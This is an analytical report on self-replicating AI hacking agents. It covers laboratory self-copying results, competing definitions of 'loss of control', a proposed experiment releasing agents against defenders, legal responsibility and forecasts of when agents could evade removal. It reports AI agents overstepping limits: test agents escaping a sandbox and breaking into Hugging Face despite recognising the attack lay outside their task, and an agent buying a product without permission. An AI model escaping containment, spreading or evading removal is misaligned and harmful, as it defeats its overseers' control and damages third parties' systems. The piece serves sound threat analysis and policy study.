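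### What the laboratory results imply

Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in the laboratory without any special training. This suggests that escape takes little general ability, at least for the steps the model carried out. If those steps had required broad competence, a model of that size should have failed every time.

But the researchers had picked the victim and divided up the work, and nobody was watching, so a clumsy attack carried no risk of detection. An agent on its own would have to decide whether a machine was worth the risk and when to leave it alone.

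Weakly defended targets may instead hide the need for judgement, and tests of a much stronger model give this view some support. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. It could not do so reliably against hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

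Those results date from April, and some of the limits were already weakening. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's harder simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. When an agent fails against a hardened network, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks judgement or hacking skill.

Each reading fits some of the stages. Judgement adds little on machines that nobody looks after, and a modest model may spread well enough there. Once people are hunting the copies, the agent plausibly needs judgement, but nobody has measured this. Getting enough computing power falls in between, because the need for judgement depends on whether the agent can run on neglected machines or has to take over well-guarded processors.

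### A test that would separate the two readings

Researchers could settle much of this question by comparing agents that are equally good at breaking into machines but differ in general ability. One could be a small model with extra training in hacking and the other a large general model, both using the same harness. The researchers would adjust the test until both agents took over the same share of undefended machines.

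The researchers would then release each agent on an isolated network, with the barriers out of its reach, and require every copy to run on processors it had captured. After some days, a team of defenders would start hunting the copies, sharing what they learned and wiping machines. The researchers would mainly measure the reproduction number, with and without the defenders. They would need many runs, since a small outbreak can die out by chance.

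Suppose both agents averaged two new copies without defenders. If adding defenders cut the small agent's average to 0.5 but the large one's only to 1.5, survival would depend largely on general ability. If both averages stayed well above one, hacking skill would be enough against defenders of that quality.

A further trial could give the small agent a guide to hiding written by experienced intruders. If the guide made up for the agent's lack of judgement, a state or a skilled criminal group could supply that judgement in advance, and a modest model would be more dangerous in their hands than in a careless developer's.

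A fall to 0.5 for both agents would be the hardest result to interpret, because the defenders would have beaten them equally and nobody could tell how much more hacking skill or general ability an agent would need to win.

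## Misuse or loss of control?

If a hacking agent survived a determined team of defenders outside the laboratory, people would disagree about what to call it. It would look like misuse because a person released it on purpose, and also like loss of control because nobody could stop it. The label affects how people count incidents, which safeguards they ask for and which legal duties apply.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The International AI Safety Report puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, according to Computer Weekly's summary. Hacking agents fit these categories badly, because a person can deliberately release an agent that then escapes everyone's control, including their own.

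### What counts as loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" had other meanings before anyone applied it to AI, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues collected several of them in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Road-safety officials use it when a car swings away from the driver's intended path, and aviation authorities use it when an aircraft leaves its flight path. A driver may recover from a skid within seconds. AI researchers usually mean something worse and longer lasting, but they disagree about how much worse.

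The International AI Safety Report uses a strict definition of loss of control. In its 2026 edition, AI systems must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a costly but possible recovery would count. Because the 2026 definition says "anyone", an agent that its operator can no longer reach is still under control if the police or the model's developer can switch it off at little cost.

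The 2026 edition recognises that a person might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control. A worm that someone released on purpose can therefore count as loss of control, even though cyberattacks have their own heading elsewhere.

But the definition covers only general-purpose AI. So does a RAND definition that Stix and colleagues quote, which also requires the consequences to be unintended. Taken literally, both exclude agents with narrow abilities, which some researchers expect to escape first. This makes little difference for now, since most hacking agents run on general models.

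Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to work out what people have in mind when they use the term. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that would count under at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed the 12 on a graph of severity, meaning how many people the event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

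- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, the inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Since none fell below the line, they concluded that deviations should not count as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it.

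The weakness of this scheme, at least for hacking agents, is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, but an incident can be severe without lasting long, or the reverse. NotPetya cost about $10 billion but did most of its damage within hours. An agent running on neglected television boxes might last for years and cost very little. Stix and colleagues list events of both kinds as a subject for further research.

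Air and colleagues instead distinguish worms that people deploy deliberately from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. States and criminals might deploy worms to evade sanctions, for example, or to keep their access to a network while defenders try to clean it. A leading model acting on its own would face more obstacles, since it would first have to get its weights out or recreate them, perhaps by training a smaller model to imitate itself. The distinction doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop the agent, because defenders would have to disable every copy in either case.

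Some definitions are much broader. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this already happens if the definition is read literally. They cite an OpenAI agent that bought a product without asking, after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. They argue for a narrower reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the European market and be able to spread at scale.

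A 2025 bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering a system that goes against its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, changes its safety limits without permission or interferes with attempts to shut it down. Some researchers also set a low bar in experiments because they need something observable. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes one study that counted any visible outside effect of an agent overstepping its limits as loss of control.

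At the other extreme, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a graded scale. Its top level applies only when corrective measures are ineffective, the harm is large, and few ways remain to contain it.

### Four cases

The table shows whether each of four hypothetical cases would count as loss of control. In the first, a criminal releases a worm with orders to spread as far as it can. In the second, a state's agent attacks a network that was not on its target list. In the third, another criminal's agent keeps stealing after the police arrest its owner. In the fourth, an agent in a company's hacking test breaks out onto the internet to help it finish the test.

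| Case | International AI Safety Report | Stix and colleagues | Air and colleagues | EU Code, read literally | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm released to spread without limit | Yes, if removing it is extremely costly | Yes, if the damage is great and hard to contain | No, a person deployed it | Yes, once nobody can shut it down | Probably not, since it follows its instructions |
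| State agent that exceeds its target list | Not while the state can recall it | No, if the state stops it early | No, a person deployed it | Yes, the state could not direct it reliably | Yes |
| Criminal's agent that outlasts the arrest | Yes, if stopping it is extremely costly for everyone else too | Yes, if the damage is great and hard to contain | No, a person deployed it | Yes, if nobody can shut it down | Probably not, since it follows its instructions |
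| Test agent that breaks out | Not if the company can stop it | No, if the damage is small | Closest to an agent acting on its own initiative | Yes | Yes |

Air and colleagues do not formally define loss of control, so their column shows which of their two threats each case resembles.

The limitless worm is the hardest case for definitions that compare an agent's behaviour with its instructions, because every copy does what it was instructed to do. It also exposes a tension in the work by Stix and colleagues. Its damage and persistence could easily make it a bounded loss of control, but they argue that loss of control begins with either misalignment or malfunction, and a worm that follows its instructions involves neither. They mention in a footnote that misuse might lead to one or the other, but leave the details for later work.

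Whether the state has lost control of its agent depends on whether it can call the agent back. Stuxnet did little harm when it spread beyond its target, but an agent that chooses its own targets could do much more before anyone noticed the mistake. If the operators noticed within an hour and the agent obeyed an order to stop, the incident would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. It would still count as loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the agent had gone beyond its intended scope.

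After the criminal is arrested, the agent keeps running the same code on the same machines and following the same instructions, but the person who could direct it is in a cell. If the police find the key to a signed stop command, like the one that ended Mozi, on a seized laptop, they gain control of the agent. If the criminal never built such a command, or the agent's copies have since rewritten that part of their code, nobody controls the agent. Whether this is loss of control could therefore depend on whether the police find a key that still works.

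The fourth case is the only one that closely matches events so far. Journalists readily used the language of lost control, as in the title of Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, stressed that the agent was pursuing a single narrow goal, the answers to its test. All three descriptions are fair. But the break-in does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could switch off the models once it understood what was happening.

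The European and American texts give the same answer for the second and fourth cases, where an agent does something its operator did not want. They differ on the first and third, where the agent is obedient but may be impossible to stop. The two deliberate releases are the strongest candidates for loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, but the split that Air and colleagues make almost reverses this result, because the test agent comes closest to acting on its own initiative. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts of the Hugging Face break-in and still disagree about whether it was loss of control.

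### Can misuse become loss of control?

An incident involving a hacking agent can be both misuse and loss of control, just as a fire set by an arsonist can burn out of control. Misuse describes why someone launched the agent, and loss of control describes what people can still do about it.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that an autonomous hacking system designed as a tool could become a "semi-independent" attacker that is difficult to redirect or shut down. The deployer might have intended espionage or theft, and the later damage might have little to do with either.

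The shift from misuse to loss of control may have no clear date. A criminal might launch ten copies of a worm and deliberately leave out any way to recall them. The criminal would give up control at once, but defenders would still have it, because they could find and wipe ten machines. If the worm reached 10,000 machines in forty countries, removing it might be extremely costly. Somewhere between ten machines and 10,000, it would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, even though the worm and its instructions had not changed. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" partly because people may be unable to tell when it happened.

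For the same reason, a deliberately released worm can count as loss of control. A common objection is that its operator never lost anything, but everyone else had control to lose, even if the operator did not.

A person can also intend only part of the harm an agent causes. A criminal who sends an agent to rob banks intends the thefts. If the agent then disables a hospital because the hospital's servers would help it attack the next bank, the criminal did not intend that harm. The thefts are misuse, and the damage to the hospital may be a failure of control, so a single label for the whole campaign would hide one or the other.

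#### The objection that the term becomes empty

If loss of control includes any harmful program that nobody can recall, it covers much old malware, including the abandoned Conficker worm. Few people would put Conficker in the same category as an AI that has escaped from a leading company. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions encourage people to "cry wolf", which could leave officials sceptical when a serious case arises.

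A definition of loss of control could require that an AI system is still making decisions. Copies of the Conficker worm followed fixed instructions, so defenders who had analysed one copy knew what the rest would do. An AI agent might respond to defenders' measures by trying something else. This ability to adapt makes an uncontrolled agent more worrying than an uncontrolled program, which is a good reason for the definition to exclude old worms.

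A second requirement is that the agent must be difficult to remove, not just that nobody has tried. A rough estimate of the effort needed to remove it is a better test of this than whether defenders have tried and failed. The latter test works for an agent in a bank's systems, but an agent on television boxes could run for years without anyone trying to remove it. Under both requirements, none of the incidents in 2026 would count as loss of control, so the term would make a meaningful distinction.

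The objection also has a more serious form. Many researchers use "loss of control" to refer to AI systems that act against people's wishes, and they study how to make systems follow instructions. That research would not help against the limitless worm, which already follows its instructions perfectly. If the term includes worms that follow instructions, someone could cite a criminal's worm as evidence that training had failed to align AI with its users, even though the worm did exactly what its user wanted.

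This is a good reason to state the cause along with the label, as in "loss of control after a deliberate release" or "loss of control after a malfunction." These phrases are clumsy, but the critics are right that "loss of control" alone reveals too little. When the cause is stated, it is reasonable to hold that one event can be both misuse and loss of control.

### Different safeguards for different causes

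The main defences against misuse are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, check who their customers are, close accounts and give selected companies early access. These measures all assume that operators can use a model only through its developer. But operators can run open-weight models themselves, and Air and colleagues note that further training can remove a model's refusals.

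The main defences against failures of control restrict what an agent can do, even if its operator has good intentions. Stix and colleagues propose looking at where the agent works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that only needs to read a database should not be able to delete it.

Some experimental evidence supports this approach. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* describes a study of 1,800 runs in which researchers varied the pressure on the agent to reach its goal, the strength of its constraints and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents overstepped their limits only when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity, and they stopped when the researchers restored the constraints. This suggests that a careless developer can prevent many failures without changing the model. The approach is unlikely to stop a criminal,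 who would give the agent every permission it could use.

A safeguard can therefore fail because it addresses the wrong cause. OpenAI could reasonably turn off its misuse filters for the hacking test because it trusted the people running it, but their trustworthiness did not protect against the models' own behaviour. A state agency might vet everyone who could launch an agent but give none of them a reliable way to stop it.

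Victims often have to respond before they know the cause. Hugging Face first thought it was facing the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, according to Scientific American, but the agents belonged to a careless developer that was happy to help. The cause made little difference in the first hours, because Hugging Face had to shut the intruders out either way. It mattered more once the company wanted to know whether the attack would resume and whom to ask.

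### European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists them among four risks that need particular attention, along with harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the Code, cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, for instance by reducing the skill attackers need. Loss of control includes self-replication and evading human oversight.

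A company that follows the Code has to assess both risks, however it labels a hacking agent, but the label could still affect the assessment. A team that studies cyber offence would probably ask how much the model helps a skilled criminal, while a team that studies loss of control would ask what the model does when nobody is directing it. Both teams could overlook a worm released without an off switch.

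The Code sets deadlines for reporting an incident based mainly on its result. A company has five days to first report a serious security breach involving its model, including a cyberattack or the model copying out its own weights. It has two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. Neither deadline depends on whether a person intended the harm.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they meet the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those requirements on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Csernatoni and Pawlak stress that the Act has a larger gap because it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not cover a state's own hacking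 agent, whatever the agent did.

California's SB 53 also separates cyberattacks from evasion of control. It requires the developers of the largest models to address "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of several things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

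These provisions fit the four cases fairly well. The obedient worm carries out cyberattacks without oversight, though it evades nobody's control, at least while its user is satisfied with it. The same is true of the agent that keeps running after its owner's arrest. The test agent evades its developer's control, and the state's agent may fit both descriptions. So the law can cover a large enough disaster in any of the four cases without anyone having to decide whether it began as misuse.

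The reporting rules are narrower. SB 53 makes loss of control a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported injuries from the 2026 break-ins. Developers must separately report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the behaviour in the break-ins might fall under that rule, but much of it would not. A breakout that badly damaged computers but hurt nobody could go unreported unless it reached the $1 billion threshold.

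SB 53 also applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that few have reached. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code places duties on a criminal who downloads a small model and builds a harness around it. Ordinary laws against hacking apply to that person instead.

### Who is responsible

Losing control of a program is a weak defence in criminal law. Robert Morris argued on appeal that he had not meant his worm to do any damage. In 1991 the court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access the computers without permission. The same defence would be weak for a criminal whose agent spread further than planned, even if they were already in prison when it did the most damage.

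A careless developer is in a different position, because the company may not have intended a break-in. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, distinguishes incidents in which people use AI to attack from incidents that the AI itself causes. In the second kind, a court is more likely to ask whether the company took reasonable care. Evidence that staff had seen warnings and continued the test would matter more than the agent's reasoning. The term "misuse" would wrongly suggest that someone intended the attack, and "loss of control" might make an avoidable mistake sound like bad luck.

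For states, the starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials and agencies do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The drafters had people in mind, and a hacking agent is neither an official nor an agency. The most natural reading is that it is a tool of the agency that launched it. It would be strange for a state to be responsible for a soldier who ignores orders but not for software that does.

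A state that released an autonomous agent into other people's networks probably could not excuse itself by arguing that the agent's behaviour was beyond anyone's control. The articles excuse a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible to meet its obligations, but not if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state accepted the risk. Releasing the agent would probably meet both of these conditions. The state would also have a duty to end a continuing breach, which it could not do if it had lost control of the agent.

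The rules are weaker for hackers who work for a state but aren't part of it. Their actions count as the state's if they were following its instructions or acting under its direction or control. A government could claim that it had hired a group to spy on one company and knew nothing about an agent that went on to attack a power grid. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that contractors and other go-betweens may become early users of such agents, which would make it harder to tell a state's operation from a private one.

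They accept that states remain responsible for the operations they launch, but think proof is the larger problem. An agent that finds its own targets and writes its own exploits may leave little evidence of what its operators told it to do. The victim would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether an attack on its hospitals was ordered or accidental. A state that had ordered the attack would have good reason to claim it had lost control of the agent, so a state that really had lost control might not be believed.

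Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend political approval and a written risk assessment before any high-risk use, along with logs of what each agent does. These records would help a state investigate its own mistakes, and sharing them could support its account of what happened. But the state would be reluctant to share them, because the logs would also reveal its methods and other targets.

Knowing who is responsible may not help anyone stop the agent. The criminal in the third case can be guilty of everything the copies do and still have no way to stop them. Somebody else then has to remove the copies, often in several countries, from computers whose owners may not know they are there. The police could clean up Emotet through the botnet's own servers, but an agent that took orders from nobody would have no such servers to take over.

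## What the forecasts say and how they have held up

No known agent could yet go on taking over machines for months after its owner's arrest. The HACCA report estimates when one might be able to by extending trends in the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or asks experts to estimate the times. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work by itself.

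### The HACCA report's dates

Ee and colleagues set their target at a 50% horizon of 192 working hours, about a month of one person's work. If the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is

months = D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on METR's software tasks. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 34 months at seven months each, which gives late 2028. For hacking, the report started from an AISI estimate of 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there takes 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives spring 2030.

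The software tasks stand in for jobs such as setting up servers. An agent would need to do these jobs in addition to hacking, so the later date is more relevant if both trends hold. Ee and colleagues call the result a suggestive sketch and note that raising the target to six months' work would require another 2.6 doublings.

### The same sum with newer figures

Both doubling times soon looked too long. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it had cut its estimated doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7. It also calculated from METR's data that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Both new figures are for an 80% success rate, but AISI's earlier estimate was the same at 50% and 80%, so it is reasonable to apply them to 50% horizons.

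For software there is also a later starting point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Reaches 192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCA report, software, December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
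| HACCA report, hacking, mid-2025 | 1 h 20 min | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 h | 4.2 months | 4.0 | Mid-2027 |
| Hacking, mid-2025, newer doubling time | 1 h 20 min | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |
| Hacking at 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 16 min | 4.7 months | 9.5 | Mid-2029 |

The software date moves more than a year earlier and the hacking date two years earlier. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cancels about half of the shift in the hacking date.

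Even the newer forecast dates for hacking may be too late. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend of doubling every 4.7 months, though it could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, so the test could not measure the limit of the model's ability. If its true horizon was 12 hours in April 2026, which AISI does not claim, four more doublings at the 4.7-month rate would bring it to 192 hours in late 2027.

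METR had a similar problem and warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the rest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks.

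### How far errors in the figures move the dates

A large error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by only a few months, because the calculation assumes the horizon grows exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the newer software rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

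The statistical uncertainty for Opus 4.6 is wider. METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours would put the 192-hour date anywhere from August 2026 to late November 2027. The choice of trend matters about as much. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the date projected from Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate would move from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

A more basic objection to extrapolating steady doublings in task length is that some doublings are much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A small improvement therefore takes a model quickly from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

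This weakens the 4.2-month figure in particular. The 80% horizon on software was still 55 minutes for GPT-5.2, so much of its growth since late 2024 took place on the easy stretch. Progress from 12 hours to 192 hours may be slower than the recent trend. Fithian analyzed only METR's tasks, so the same effect may or may not appear in AISI's hacking tasks.

Whoever releases an agent also needs the model's weights. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models perform as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that was six to ten months for most of 2025. Adding that delay to the newer dates puts an open-weight model with a one-month hacking horizon between late 2028 and early 2030, depending on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. The delay would not apply to a state that stole a leading model.

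### Why 50% success on a test can mislead

An agent with a 50% success rate may fail at a particular task even after repeated attempts. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. An attacker with one particular target may find that the agent always fails against it, while a worm can spread through easy targets alone.

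The tests also differ from real work in ways that make the models look more capable. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answer. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would push the mid-2027 software date back 21 months, to spring 2029. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would push the date back further. However, his comparison covers research work, and breaking into a machine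 is closer to a test with a checkable answer.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the same division in METR's November results, with models still improving exponentially on some tasks but lagging on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Training works best where success can be checked quickly, as with a break-in. An agent trying to stay hidden may learn that it made a mistake only weeks later, when defenders wipe the machine. Agents may therefore become good at spreading well before they can survive for long.

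Other features of the tests understate what an agent could do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In its simulated company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still improving at that limit.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be smaller than it looks. In March METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to GPT-5.2, its 50% horizon would fall from 6.6 to about 4.3 hours, and its 80% horizon would rise from 55 to about 110 minutes.

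A worm may not need to be able to complete month-long tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on each other. Most of a worm's work is like this, since each replication takes an hour or less and a copy that fails can try another machine. An agent spying on a network has to map it, wait for a chance and avoid contradicting its own earlier actions, which is a task of weeks or months. The HACCA extrapolation therefore applies much better to espionage than to worms, and it gives little reason to think that a worm couldn't spread before 2028.

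Results against harder targets are also changing quickly. In April, Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on AISI's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which someone who stole the weights might also try to do.

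### Published probabilities

Few forecasts give a probability that a hacking agent will be the first AI to spread beyond anyone's control, or of anything similar. The HACCA report gives dates for when such agents might be feasible, and calls a lasting loss of control a tail risk without giving a percentage. METR's 2026 assessment found that agents inside AI companies could "plausibly" start a small rogue deployment, which is a judgement about their ability, not about how often it will happen.

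The most relevant numbers come from a 2026 survey by Halstead and Righetti. The typical respondent thought it at least 90% likely that, in a given year, some lone hobbyist would be reckless enough to launch a destructive worm. The survey covers only willingness, and it covers worms in general, so the answers help assess only the first step of the claim.

Forecasting uncontrolled AI spread is difficult partly because it is hard to write a question that someone could later settle. A workable one might be whether, before 1 January 2031, a public investigation will find that copies of an AI agent kept running for 30 days after its operator or a national authority tried to stop them, using weights stored on machines without the owners' consent. Forecasters would have to predict the discovery as well as the event, because the question would miss an agent that a state lost control of and never admitted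 to, or one that ran unnoticed on old television boxes.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

Forecasts of what AI models can do have mostly been too cautious. In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

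On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. If horizons kept doubling every 4.2 months, the longest would be about 60 hours in December.

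The HACCA report's hacking trend became outdated even sooner. Its eight-month doubling time implied a 50% horizon of about three hours by April 2026, but by then Mythos Preview was completing tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The report used the best estimate available at the time and warned that progress might speed up. But AISI replaced that trend within months, so it is a weak basis for predicting a date four years away.

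These misses do not mean that every forecast about hacking agents is too low. Most of the predictions Todd and Cotra scored concerned tests or other things that are easy to count. Naam's figures suggest that people who extrapolate from tests to real work have forecast too high. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is also weak evidence about the accuracy of their answers to Halstead and Righetti, because those answers were judgments of how reckless people are.

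The HACCA report includes a story about a hacking agent that escapes from a test in 2029. Ee and colleagues wrote it as an illustration, not a prediction of the date, but it probably came closer to events than they expected, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. The two cases differ in important ways. In the story, an engineer notices odd logs within hours, whereas OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in only after the victim had. The fictional officials cannot tell the public what they know, but OpenAI announced eight days after the break-in ended that its models were responsible. Only the fictional agent had its own weights, which let it return months later.

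An agent therefore escaped from a test years earlier than in the story, but none has survived after escaping. In the story, escape led to survival because the agent was already good at both.

In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the summer's incident was a failure of security rather than a model running wild, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the break-in. Still, many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, so poor security is only part of the explanation. Their point also matters for forecasting, because careless security is common and hard to predict from a model's test scores. Escapes may therefore depend more on how people run their tests than on when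 a horizon reaches 192 hours.

Organisations can also learn from incidents. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own agents acted against real people in July. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Projections from the summer's rate of incidents should allow for such changes, at least among the organisations that made them.

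### Splitting the claim into steps

Without a published probability, one way to estimate how likely the claim is to be true is to split it into steps and multiply their probabilities. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this works for the chance that, by the end of 2030, a hacking agent becomes the first AI to spread beyond anyone's control. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened. The low values stand for a sceptic's view and the high values for a worried expert's.

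| Step | Middle value | Low to high | Answer if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: someone lets loose an agent that carries its own weights | 90% | 70% to 99% | 2.0% to 2.9% |
| Spread: at least one such agent makes more than one new copy per copy on real networks | 40% | 15% to 80% | 1.0% to 5.2% |
| Self-supply: it keeps finding processors without its operator's help | 30% | 5% to 70% | 0.4% to 6.0% |
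| Survival: it outlasts a serious effort to remove it | 30% | 10% to 70% | 0.9% to 6.0% |
| No earlier escape: no other kind of AI gets out of control first | 80% | 30% to 95% | 1.0% to 3.1% |

Multiplying the middle values gives a probability of about 2.6%. The low values give about 0.016%, and the high values about 37%. This range is too wide for the method to produce a reliable probability from present evidence, but the method does show which disagreements matter most.

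Self-supply affects the final probability more than any other step. Its probability could be anywhere from 5% to 70%, and because the steps are multiplied together, that range changes the result by a factor of 14. The range is wide because no experiment has tested whether an agent can keep replacing its processors for weeks while their owners take them back. Someone who thinks the agent can run on neglected machines might choose 70%, while someone who thinks it must rent data-centre hardware under a false name might choose 5%.

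The probability of release has the least effect on the overall estimate. Halstead and Righetti's survey makes it seem very likely that somebody would be reckless enough to do it, and raising the probability from 90% to certainty would add only 0.3 percentage points to the estimate. Discouraging attackers would help little unless it worked on nearly all of them. Cutting the probability to 70% would reduce the estimate by about a fifth.

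Treating the steps as unrelated can make the answer too small. An agent with good judgement would be better both at finding processors and at surviving a clean-up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents will have good judgement, and that each of these two steps has a 55% chance of success if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Each step then has an average chance of 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 9%. But the chance of passing both is 15%, because agents that pass one step usually have the good judgement that helps them pass the other. Using 15% instead of 9% would raise the overall answer from 2.6% to 4.4%.

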